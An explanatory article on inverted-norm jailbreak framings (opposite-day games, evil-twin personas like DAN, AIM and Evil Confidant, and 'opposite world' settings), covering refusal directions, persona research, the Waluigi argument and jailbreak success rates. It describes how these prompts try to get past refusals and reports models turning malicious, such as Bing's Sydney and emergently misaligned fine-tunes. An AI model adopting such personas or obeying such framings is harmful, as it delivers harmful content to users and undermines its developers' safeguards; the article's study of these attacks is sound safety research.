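# Inverted-norm framings in language models, from opposite day games to evil twin personas: do they share a mechanism?

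## Refusal, the Assistant persona and directions inside a model

An inverted-norm framing is a prompt that declares a local setting in which the normal judgements of what is true, good or permitted are reversed. The mildest example is the children's game opposite day, in which a user tells a language model to give the opposite of the real answer to every question. If the user then asks whether the Earth is larger than the sun, the right answer within the game is yes. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) put this question into a short scripted dialogue, wrote the false "yes" themselves, and examined what happened to the model's internal states.

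Other framings reverse the speaker or the setting instead of the answers. For example, the prompt gives the model an evil twin or describes a planet where cruelty is a virtue. Such prompts matter for safety because they sometimes work as jailbreaks, getting a model to comply with a harmful request it would refuse if asked plainly. The wording alone doesn't show whether games, characters and worlds that reverse norms act on the same thing inside a model. They may all displace the model's usual character, or they may leave it in place and break the link between recognising harm and refusing it. It is also possible that the game works like a "not" in front of the answer and shares no mechanism with the evil twin.

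Deciding between these possibilities requires measuring what happens inside a model, and those measurements are easy to misread without knowing roughly how the model works and where its refusals come from.

### How a text predictor comes to refuse

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. To produce an answer, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. In pre-training, the first phase of training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts well across a very large collection of documents.

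This phase produces a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

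Predicting text well requires more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A plausible next paragraph depends on what David wants and what Linda doesn't know, so a good predictor needs some internal model of both. The same is true of web forums, novels and speeches. Pre-training therefore leaves a model able to produce the text of many characters, or personas, and the training objective does not favour decent ones.

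This further training is called post-training. Developers wrap each conversation in a template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins, and then train the model to give the kind of replies they want. Lambert divides post-training into stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies one token at a time. Preference fine-tuning compares whole replies and pushes the model towards the better one and away from the worse. A newer stage uses reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. The Assistant persona is the character that speaks in the trained model's replies, and it is helpful and harmless by default. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training mostly selects and refines this character from the repertoire that pre-training built up, though they are unsure how complete that account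 is.

Models learn to refuse through the same process. In the supervised stage, developers can pair harmful requests with replies that decline, so the model learns to begin with something like "I'm sorry". In the preference stage, refusals score higher than compliant replies to harmful requests, while helpful replies score higher on ordinary requests, which keeps the model from refusing everything. Some developers also train models to reason about a request before answering it. Most of this training acts on the model's outputs. It strengthens whatever internal computation leads to refusals on the training examples, and developers don't write a rule into the network that tests for harm and then declines. A prompt unlike those examples might interfere with that computation at any step.

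### The residual stream and its directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's original vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. It does no processing itself, but serves as a shared channel through which one layer's output can reach much later layers.

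Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the present one. A second component, the MLP, then works on each token's vector separately. If *h* is the state of the residual stream at one token as it enters a layer, then

*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h* and the states of earlier tokens)

*h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

and *h*″ goes on to the next layer. After the last layer the model converts the state at the final token into probabilities for the next one. The vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

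A single entry of such a vector need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the layers to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are lines in the space along which some concept varies. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) plotted the states that Llama 2 models form on simple true and false statements, such as which country a city is in, and found that the true ones separated fairly cleanly from the false ones. Concepts often lie along straight lines, but this is an empirical regularity that may not hold for a given concept.

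The standard way to find a direction is the difference of means. The researcher collects examples that have the concept and examples that lack it, runs the model on all of them, and records the state *h* at the same layer and the same token position each time. Then

*d* = (mean of *h* over examples with the concept) − (mean of *h* over examples without it)

and dividing *d* by its own length gives a unit vector *r*, which keeps the direction and drops the size. The recipe never changes, only the two sets of examples do. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, contrasted harmful with harmless requests and got the refusal direction. A persona vector contrasts replies that show some character trait with replies that do not. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had models play characters from a list of 275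 and subtracted the average state over those roles from the average state of the default Assistant. The difference is the Assistant Axis of their title.

A direction found by subtracting a model's activations on one set of prompts from its activations on another can reflect any difference between the sets. When the sets are harmful and harmless requests, they differ in harmfulness, but the model is also about to refuse the harmful ones, and subtraction alone cannot separate these two differences. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether models distinguish them internally.

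### Reading a state and changing it

Once researchers have a unit direction *r*, they can do two kinds of thing with it. They can measure, or they can intervene.

The basic measurement is the projection, *h*·*r*, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. It measures how far the state lies along the direction. A probe is a simple classifier that uses such a measurement to label a state "true" or "false", or "harmful" or "harmless". Some probes use the difference of means as their direction, while others use logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the direction that best separates the two sets.

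Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the state while the model runs, *h* + *a r*, and watching how the output changes. Ablation removes whatever part of the state lies along the direction:

*h* − (*h*·*r*) *r*

A made-up example with two numbers per state shows the arithmetic. Suppose two harmful requests put a model in the states (3, 5) and (5, 5), and two harmless requests put it in (0, 2) and (2, 0). The means are (4, 5) and (1, 1). Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives *d* = (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing *d* by its length gives *r* = (0.6, 0.8).

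Suppose a new request produces the state (2, 6). Its projection on *r* is 2 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 6. The harmful examples project to 5.8 and 7, and the harmless ones to 1.6 and 1.2, so a probe with its cut-off halfway between the two averages, at 3.9, would class the new request as harmful. Ablation gives (2, 6) − 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.6, 1.2). This state has zero projection on *r*, and the part at right angles to *r* is unchanged. Steering can instead increase the projection. Adding *d* to the harmless state (2, 0) gives (5, 4), which projects to 6.2, within the range of the harmful examples.

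But the ablated state does not resemble a harmless one. Harmless states in this toy model project to about 1.4, while ablation sets the projection to 0, a value that none of the four examples has. In a real model, an intervention can also produce a state that no ordinary text would, which makes it hard to tell whether a change in behaviour reflects the concept or just damage from the intervention.

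### Where on the text the measurement falls

A model has a separate state for every token, so any description of its state has to specify the token. Attention in these models does not cover later tokens, so the state at a token can reflect only that token and the ones before it. An opposite-day announcement at the start of a conversation can therefore affect every later state, but one placed after the request cannot affect the states at the request's tokens.

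Three token positions matter here. The request tokens are those of the user's actual request, excluding any framing around it. Researchers usually take the last of them, because by then the model has processed the whole request, which makes that token a natural place to look for a judgement about the content.

The answer-start tokens, which come next, close the user's message and open the reply. They are the last template tokens a model processes before it begins its answer. They are the same in every conversation, so any difference between two states there must have come from the earlier text. Arditi and colleagues worked in this region because they wanted to see the model forming its response. Behavioural evidence also suggests that refusal takes shape here. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, an online summary of the work by Zhao and colleagues, reports that models refuse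 far fewer harmful instructions when the researchers delete the template tokens that normally follow the instruction. The model has already processed the whole request by the last request token, so comparing its state there with its state at the last answer-start token shows what changes over the few tokens from one to the other.

Some studies measure the model's state on the tokens of the answer. Lu and colleagues average over all of these tokens, which suits a question about the character a model is playing, since character shows in a whole reply. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) average over the first 32 tokens to study harm and refusal. Lampinen and colleagues append "Yes" to a question, record the state on that word, and then do the same with "No". This lets them compare a true and a false answer to the same question, including the answer the model would never have given. But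 because the answer is already in the text when they measure, the state on "Yes" cannot have caused that "Yes", and they accept that their main measurements leave the causal role of these states open.

Two studies can therefore report opposite results about "harm" in the same model and both be correct, if one measured on the request and the other on the answer. In a plain prompt, the last token of the user's message is also the last token of the request, but a framing may continue after the request, for instance by repeating the rules of the game. A measurement at the end of the message then falls on the framing instead of the request.

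### What correlation, steering and ablation can each show

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about model internals by the evidence they require, and use refusal as their worked example. If a probe at some layer predicts well whether the model will refuse, that supports the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer. It doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might hold some other concept that drives both that layer's state and the model's behaviour. The same concern applies to inverted-norm framings. An opposite-day prompt is not only reversed but also longer and sillier than a bare question, so a direction that separates the two kinds of prompt could be tracking length or silliness.

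An accurate probe does not necessarily find a direction that the model uses. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities, then steered a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model along the resulting directions to try to make it treat false statements about Spanish vocabulary as true. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "true" as confidently as it labelled true ones. The logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-of-means direction 0.77, although the two kinds of probe classified the vocabulary statements about equally well.

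Interventions support stronger claims. If steering along a direction produces a behaviour, the direction is sufficient for it, at least in the contexts tested. There is evidence that the direction is also necessary if ablating it removes the behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for testing both interventions on many prompts and comparing the results with controls, because either can push the model's internal state outside its normal range. Steering also requires choosing a strength. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the Assistant and its personas, uses a conventional setting chosen to keep the output readable.

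Ablation can also fail to remove information because a model may store it twice. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal case, a state (*y*, *y*) that stores one value in both coordinates. Ablating the first coordinate leaves (0, *y*). The old probe fails, but a new probe can still recover *y*, and so can any later layer that uses the second coordinate. In every case Jiang checked, a probe retrained after the ablation recovered its original accuracy. Removing directions one after another until no linear probe could do better than chance reduced relative accuracy on the task by 0.71 and 0.89 in two pretrained models, compared with less than 0.03 for random sets of directions of the same size.

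Jiang worked with small models on tasks such as counting brackets, so the figures are weak evidence about refusal in a chatbot, but the same reasoning applies. When an ablation changes nothing, the model may not be using the direction or may have a redundant copy of it, and the experiment alone cannot distinguish the two. A large change is better evidence, though it shows only that the model is fragile along that direction. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that an intervention can show that changing a state changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that it has targeted *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for a new jailbreak.

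None of these tests is enough on its own to show that two framings share a mechanism. If an opposite-day prompt and an evil-twin prompt both lower the projection on the same direction, that is a correlation, which a shared side effect could also produce. A better experiment would find the direction using only one framing, cancel the shift along that direction while the model processes the other framing, and check whether the ordinary behaviour returns.

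## Three families of framing: reversal games, split personas and invented worlds

That experiment needs two framings that really differ, and the published catalogues of jailbreaks make them harder to choose. The catalogues sort prompts by style, so one device can appear under several headings. One example is "opposite mode", in which the user tells a chatbot that whatever it normally forbids is now good. The blog post *classifying chatgpt exploits* (midgleyc, 2022) lists it as a hypothetical situation, along with plays and thought experiments. *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists an "Opposite Mode" under simulations of another AI system. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) puts it under role play, alongside criminals and malicious experts.

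Sorting framings by what they reverse is more useful for a question about mechanism. A reversal game reverses the answers, a split persona reverses the speaker, and an invented world reverses the setting. This sorting describes only the text of the prompt, so it doesn't show whether the three families share a mechanism.

### Reversing the answers

Opposite day is a game much older than chatbots. As a prompt, it needs only an announcement, a rule and a question. In the version that Lampinen and colleagues wrote by hand, the announcement and the rule are one short sentence each. The prompt doesn't give the model a new name or character, describe another world or raise questions of right and wrong, so the ordinary Assistant appears to be playing a game.

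In the scripted reply, the model says that since today is *not* opposite day, it will *not* give opposite answers. Read literally, this is a refusal to play, but under the game's rule it means the model agrees. The conversation therefore contains a worked example of the rule before the first factual question.

Opposite mode is harder to classify. It was in circulation by 14 December 2022, the date of midgleyc's post, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It reverses what the model is permitted to do, although its name suggests a game about answers. Yu and colleagues describe the pattern as asking a model to behave oppositely so that prohibited content becomes allowed. A prompt that does only this is still a reversal game, but it reverses the model's conduct instead of its facts. If the prompt also gives the "mode" a name, a temperament and a regular turn after the normal model's answer,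 the mode becomes a second speaker.

### Reversing the speaker

Users tried evil characters soon after ChatGPT's release. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, a collection of attempts from early December 2022, includes the suggestion that a chatbot pretend to be an evil character in a play. A split persona needs a character, an account of that character's values, and an instruction to answer as the character and stay in the part. The literal instruction is to perform a role, with no stated rule that true answers should become false.

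The best-known example is DAN, short for "do anything now". According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), a 22-year-old college student who gave only the name Walker posted the prompt on Reddit in December 2022. It described a character that had broken free of the usual rules for AI. Despite the headline, Walker told the newspaper that the goal was not to turn ChatGPT evil, as others had tried to do. Strictly speaking, DAN removes norms without inverting them. A character with reversed values ought to prefer the harmful answer, but a lack of rules gives DAN no particular reason to prefer it. DAN belongs with the split personas mainly because the prompt defines it by contrast with ChatGPT and many later prompts based on it made the second character bad.

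Kotaku, a games site, showed ChatGPT answering a question about the date and time twice. It said in its own voice that it couldn't know, but as the DAN persona it gave the date as 14 December 2022 and a time to the minute.

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a stricter form of this pairing among 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. They grouped the prompts by similarity of wording. In the group they named "Opposite", one role responds normally and another consistently opposes whatever the first has said. The second role therefore has a specific text to reverse, which most split personas lack. "Evil twin" is among the ten most distinctive terms of a different group, along with "fictional", "forest" and "house", so at least some of the evil twin prompts also included a fictional setting.

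Other prompts drop the normal voice altogether. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (Salinas and Morstatter, 2024) describes two that were popular in late 2023. Evil Confidant casts the model as a confidant without remorse or ethics. AIM sets up a conversation in which Niccolò Machiavelli questions an amoral machine. The Waluigi argument, which concerns this family, is that training a well-behaved character makes its opposite easier to call up.

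### Reversing the setting

An invented-world framing changes the setting but not the speaker. The user describes a place with different rules of conduct, then asks what happens there or what an inhabitant would do. Looser fictional framings were already among the release-day tricks. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), by Inie, Stray and Derczynski, documents a clear example of the inverted version, drawn from interviews with people who attack language models as a hobby or a job. One interviewee described setting up an "opposite world" and asking what its "goody two-shoes" character might do.

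As that question shows, the device keeps the word for a virtuous person but uses the setting to change what virtue consists of, so the request sounds like one for good behaviour.

0din's *Opposite World*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, defines the device as a fictional scenario in which norms, ethics or the rules of reality are "inverted or altered". Inverting a norm is quite different from altering it, because an inverted world counts wrong as right. Yu and colleagues' "Imagined Scenario" ranges from a universe where the law doesn't constrain behaviour to a dialogue between film characters planning a crime, and neither example inverts a norm. The universe lacks one, while the film keeps all the usual ones, since a robbery in a heist film is still a crime and the characters know it.

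Prompt writers also nest these settings. Yu and colleagues describe a hybrid that builds a world without legal restrictions, puts another AI inside it, and has that AI talk to its creator. The prompts that Shen and colleagues group under "Virtualization" first set up a fictional world, in which the model acts as a virtual machine, and then place every other tactic inside it. With each layer, the model moves further from speaking for itself. The user is nominally asking for a report of what a character says rather than for forbidden content.

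### What travels with the reversal

Real prompts usually combine a reversal with several other devices, and researchers who ignore those devices can mistakenly attribute their effects to the reversal.

The most innocent framing is an ordinary role. People ask chatbots to act as translators, storytellers and Linux terminals, roles with no unusual values. When Shen and colleagues mapped prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks lay close to harmless prompts about games, players and stories. A filter based only on meaning would have trouble telling them apart.

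Refusal Suppression, a technique Salinas and Morstatter tested, forbids certain words and constructions, including the standard way of declining. It doesn't introduce a character or another world, or change what counts as right or wrong. Encoding a request changes its spelling but not its values. Inie and colleagues class encodings such as Base64 as "language" strategies, separately from personas and possible worlds. A user who claims a special privilege, such as a "developer mode", leaves the norms in place but claims to be exempt from them. Later DAN prompts also added pressure. Version 5.0 included a score that fell whenever ChatGPT left character and a threat that ChatGPT would cease to exist if the score reached zero.

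Yu and colleagues tried to separate some of these ingredients by altering AIM, the most effective prompt in their collection, one part at a time and measuring how often it still got the models to produce misinformation. Renaming the AI character made little difference. Deleting the language that made the character evil cut the success rate by almost half, and so did deleting the insistence that it never refuse. They tested only one prompt this way, on models from 2023, but the result is a reason not to assume that an evil persona works because it is evil.

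### What "opposite" asks for

For a yes/no question, "opposite" has an exact meaning because there are only two possible answers and the rule swaps them. Swapping again gives back the original answer, so the game loses no information. A player who knows the rule and hears "yes" can work out that the true answer is "no", so a false answer on opposite day deceives nobody who is playing.

Reversal becomes ambiguous when a question has more than two possible answers. If someone asks for the capital of France, every city except Paris is wrong, but none is the opposite of Paris. The model has to pick one of them, and a listener could not work out the right answer from its choice. Reversing a character is ambiguous too. The opposite of a doctor might be a patient, a quack or a poisoner, depending on which trait is reversed.

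Requests are worse, because there are at least two things to reverse: the decision whether to help and the content of the help. Suppose a user declares opposite day and then asks about dogs.

| What the model reverses | "How do I keep my dog healthy?" | "How do I make my neighbour's dog ill?" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Good advice | A refusal |
| Its decision to help or refuse | A refusal | Harmful instructions |
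| The content of the answer | Advice that would make a dog ill | Advice that would keep a dog well |
| Only its refusals | Good advice | Harmful instructions |

"Do the opposite" can faithfully be read as reversing the decision or reversing the content, and it is unclear from the instruction which the user meant. Each reading produces one safe output and one unsafe output, but for different questions. A model that reverses its decision answers a harmful question and refuses a harmless one, whereas a model that reverses the content gives a harmless answer to the harmful question and a harmful answer to the harmless one.

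Someone attempting a jailbreak wants the behavior in the bottom row, which keeps the model's helpfulness and removes its limits, much as Walker's prompt did. This isn't really a reversal. An opposite-mode prompt produces this behavior only if the model infers that the user wants refusals reversed and everything else unchanged.

The model has to infer the user's purpose from context. If the questions are about planets, the user probably wants wrong facts. If the user announces opposite day just before a request the model would ordinarily refuse, they probably want the refusal reversed, which is also strong evidence of an attack. A model that can work out which reading the user wants has most of what it needs to see why they want it. Understanding the prompt better could therefore make a model easier or harder to jailbreak, depending on whether it uses that understanding to comply or to recognize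 the attack.

The readings also differ in whether their answers are useful outside the game. A false "yes" about the size of the Earth is useless elsewhere, but instructions for harming a dog still work. Similarly, an invented planet where cruelty is a virtue has the same chemistry as Earth unless the user specifies otherwise, so reversing its ethics changes what is acceptable there but doesn't change how any method works. If the model reversed the facts too, an attacker would get nothing usable.

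Salinas and Morstatter provide some evidence on whether an evil character also reverses answers. They tested the Evil Confidant prompt on 11 harmless tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or a sentence grammatical. GPT-3.5 scored 78.6% without the persona and 60.4% with it, and few of its replies were invalid. Eight of the 11 tasks have only two possible labels, so if the persona had swapped the labels, as opposite day would, accuracy should have dropped to roughly 21% or lower. The actual drop was less than a third of that size, and the model still gave the right label more often than not. The persona seems to have made the model less accurate or more erratic rather than making it reverse every answer. The result for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 is harder to interpret. Its accuracy fell from 65.0% to 18.0%, but invalid replies to this prompt, which can't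 score as correct, became more frequent as the Llama models got larger.

### How common the framings were, and how well they worked

Most early jailbreaks relied on some form of pretending. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) found it to be the most prevalent type, and all but two of the prompts in that study used it. Of the 448 prompts that Yu and colleagues gathered online, 218 simulated another AI and 141 used role play, together 80% of the total. In 2025, Giarrusso and colleagues still described role play as one of the most used approaches. They had collected 1,364 dialogues in which 48 master's students in Rome attacked Minerva-7B, a small Italian model.

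The categories also include roles with ordinary values and simulated AIs that are merely more powerful or less restricted, so the share of prompts that invert any norm must be smaller than these figures, perhaps much smaller.

Early success rates vary widely, partly because the studies counted different things. Yu and colleagues counted any reply short of an outright refusal as a success. By that lenient standard, simulated AIs succeeded 27% of the time, role play 24% and hybrids 29% across GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Shen and colleagues required an actual answer to the question, yet measured a higher average of 68.5% on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Their prompts came from the 11 largest groups, which probably favours prompts that worked well enough for people to keep sharing them. Their questions also covered legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, which the model often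 answered without a jailbreak.

The plain request is therefore the right baseline. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes the same comparison, using human-written jailbreaks and a standard set of harmful requests.

| Model version | Plain request | With human-written jailbreaks | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
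| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | Shen and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | Shen and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | Shen and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 33.8% | 3.1% | Wu and colleagues |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 20.9% | 12.1% | Wu and colleagues |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 9.7% | 2.6% | Wu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek, distilled, 32B | 40.0% | 41.2% | Wu and colleagues |

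By the end of 2023, the famous prompts made harmful requests less likely to succeed on OpenAI's models. On the November version of GPT-3.5, such requests succeeded several times more often without the prompts. On the larger distilled DeepSeek models, roughly two in five harmful requests succeeded with or without them.

Shen and colleagues suspect that the prompts backfired because OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. When they combined the failed prompts with harmless questions, such as the sum of 1 and 1, the November version of GPT-3.5 refused those too. Salinas and Morstatter found that, on the same version, AIM and a developer-mode prompt led to invalid replies, mostly stock refusals, on about 90% of harmless labelling items, whereas Evil Confidant led to few. The safeguard seems to have responded to particular well-known texts, since one that responded to wicked characters in general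 should have caught Evil Confidant as well. Paraphrasing the old prompts brought the average success rate back up from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, which supports this explanation.

A low score for a famous prompt such as DAN is therefore weak evidence about the framing behind it, because the model may have learned to recognize that prompt rather than to resist reversed norms.

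### Current models

The same doubt applies to the newer figures. *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (2026) used DAN as a baseline on 12 harmful tasks. DAN failed every time on the GPT models, including GPT-4.1, and succeeded on three tasks (25%) with each of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. By 2026 DAN was more than three years old and one of the most widely copied jailbreaks, so its failure on GPT-4.1 is unsurprising and doesn't show whether an unfamiliar opposite world would have done better.

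Attackers have largely moved on. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, observe that stronger safeguards push attackers towards more complex jailbreaks. They also find that jailbreaks can damage a model's other abilities, as Evil Confidant did to GPT-3.5's labelling, but that this damage shrinks as models improve. Across 28 jailbreaks, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while the much stronger Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%.

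The best figures for the models of mid-2026 come from automated attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an attacker model against Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and counted a jailbreak only when at least four of five judge models confirmed it. One method was a tree search, in which the attacker tries many variants of a prompt and develops the promising ones. Among attempts that got a reply, it succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. Fable 5 replied to only 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1, so the success rates over all attempts were about 5% for Fable 5 and 9% for each of the others. The campaign wasn't specific to inverted norms, so these percentages aren't success rates for evil twins or reversed worlds. They do show that an extensive search still finds prompts that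 work on well-defended models, so it is unsafe to assume that every inverted-norm framing has stopped working, as DAN has.

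## First view: the framing makes the model play another character

The simplest explanation of how an evil twin prompt gets past a model's refusals is that the model is no longer speaking as the Assistant. The prompt describes a character without scruples, and the model predicts what that character would write. This doesn't require any malfunction, because a model that can write different characters can also write an unscrupulous one. The framing only has to make that character likely to speak next.

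Some people who hold this view think that training a model to be good makes its exact opposite unusually easy to call up. Others think the evil twin is one character among many, any of which can displace the Assistant if the prompt gives enough evidence for it.

### The Waluigi argument

In the forum post *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), Cleo Nardo argues for a special link between a character and its opposite. Waluigi is the scheming counterpart of Luigi in the Mario video games. Nardo uses "luigi" for the well-behaved character that developers want and "waluigi" for its opposite.

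The argument treats a language model as a mixture of the many kinds of source that could have produced the text so far, such as an encyclopaedia, a bad film script or a forum quarrel. The model averages their predictions, giving more weight to the sources that fit the prompt. A description in a prompt therefore works as evidence of the text's source rather than as a command. If the prompt gives a character an IQ of 9000, the answers may get worse, because such characters mostly appear in bad fiction, where geniuses make stupid mistakes.

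Suppose a prompt has a character called Bob declare that croissants are terrible and that bacon and eggs are the only breakfast for a patriot. A reader who saw this on the first page of a novel would suspect that Bob lives under a regime that dictates what people eat for breakfast, and that he secretly opposes it. The text that presents Bob as hating croissants therefore also raises the probability that he secretly loves them. Nardo gives three reasons to expect this effect in general and regards them as one explanation put three ways, but some could be right and others wrong.

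One reason is that rules tend to appear where people break them. If a forum has a rule against discussing pink elephants, somebody there has probably discussed them. This pattern probably holds in web text, so there is reason to expect trouble from prompts that list prohibitions. It applies less clearly to post-training, which mostly adjusts the model by scoring its replies and leaves no written rule for later text to contradict.

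Another reason concerns description length. Nardo represents a character as a list of traits with a strength and a sign for each, for example polite +0.8 and racist −0.7. Nearly all the information goes into defining the traits, so once the hero is specified, a few extra bits will flip the signs and produce the villain. But a few extra bits will also produce many other characters. Five traits allow 31 ways of flipping at least one sign, and only one of them flips all five. An assistant who is rude but honest takes about as few extra bits to specify as a complete villain. Nardo also grants that what matters inside a model is probably how likely the model makes the character, not how long the character's description is. With that change the step no longer derives anything, because the probability of the villain given the hero is what the argument was supposed to establish.

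Some experimental evidence suggests that a model needs little information to start playing a villain. It comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it malicious on unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers in narrow domains. The model became broadly misaligned, even though its only training signal was a score for each reply, which carries very little information. Wang and colleagues infer that this general misalignment is "easy to specify" and that the model may already represent it.

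Wang and colleagues also repeated the training on "helpful-only" models, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests. If training a model to be scrupulous makes the opposite character easier to bring out, as Nardo argues, these models should have been harder to make misaligned. Under supervised fine-tuning they became misaligned about as easily as the safety-trained models, and under reinforcement learning they became more misaligned. The comparison is imperfect because a helpful-only model still has a trained character, but it shows no sign of the effect Nardo predicted.

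The last reason is that fiction pairs heroes with villains. In *101 Dalmatians*, Roger and Anita are kind, love dogs and want a family, and a practised viewer can almost deduce Cruella de Vil from them. But a conversation with a chatbot may not resemble the opening of a story closely enough for the pattern to carry over, and Nardo offers examples rather than a measurement. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper, later gave the effect a formal mechanism by treating a model as a combination of sub-agents. This mechanism shows how the effect could arise but doesn't establish that it occurs.

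### Whether the villain stays

Nardo's boldest claim is that once the model starts playing the villain, it does not stop. Polite behaviour never rules out a villain, who may be posing as a hero. But heroes don't pose as villains, so a single villainous line is enough to rule out the hero, and in a long enough conversation the model will produce such a line by chance. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can't help, on this account, because a villain who behaves well under observation earns the same scores as a real hero.

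Nardo's evidence came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney. It turned rude or rebellious in several published conversations, and in the examples Nardo had seen, it never became polite again. But those examples came from a list of Bing behaving badly, which was less likely to include conversations in which the chatbot recovered.

Readers of the post found a mistake in the theory. If a mixture of characters updates correctly, the probability that a villain is ever revealed can't exceed the probability initially assigned to villains. Suppose the hero is always polite, the villain is polite half the time and rude half the time, and the two start out equally probable. The hero is twice as likely as the villain to say each polite line, so after ten polite lines the odds against the villain are 1,024 to 1. At the start, the probability of ever seeing a rude line is 50%, the same as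 the probability of the villain.

Others replied that a model reads only a limited stretch of text. If it can hold ten lines, the odds against the villain never rise above 1,024 to 1, while one rude line rules out the hero, so the villain must eventually appear. The wait would average about 2,000 lines with these numbers. Nardo accepted that the limited memory favours villains but conceded that the transitions "aren't inevitable", since a model can also get stuck in other states, such as repeating one word. The premise that one line rules out the hero is also too strong. Language models assign some probability to almost any continuation, so a rude line is strong but not conclusive evidence of a villain, and some stories have villains who reform.

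A commenter also objected to the claim about training, pointing out that a character who behaves well throughout training and later rants about toaster ovens would earn perfect scores too, yet nobody expects training to produce one. The hidden villain can become more likely relative to the hero only if training favours the villain somewhere, and equal scores don't favour either character.

Measurements on current models also suggest that departures from the Assistant are not permanent. Lu and colleagues ran conversations of up to 15 turns between models and simulated users, and tried to predict the model's position on the Assistant Axis from the meaning of the user's latest message. The message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the position depends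 more on the latest message than on the model's previous position. The previous position may still have some effect, because the latest message reflects the earlier conversation. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of long coding sessions with 23 models, found that one anchoring message largely restored the Assistant's usual manner after it had drifted. Neither study tested the question directly by starting with a model deep in a villain's part.

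### The Assistant as the most probable character

Marks and colleagues keep the mixture of characters but drop the claim about opposites. In their persona selection model, a model learns a distribution over personas during pre-training, including many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each later training example counts as evidence, adding weight to hypotheses that predict the desired reply and reducing the weight of the others. The result is still a distribution, so the text of a conversation can shift it again.

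They apply this to many-shot jailbreaks, which fill a prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The examples are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. The resulting character is compliant but not necessarily evil, which fits DAN better than Nardo's inversion does.

Emergent misalignment fits the account well, because an assistant that quietly inserts security holes is more likely to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic than a conscientious engineer. Another example is close to an inverted-norm framing. Researchers trained a model to respond like the good Terminator of the second film. A prompt that set the date to 1984, the year in which the first film is set, was enough to make the model behave like that film's evil Terminator.

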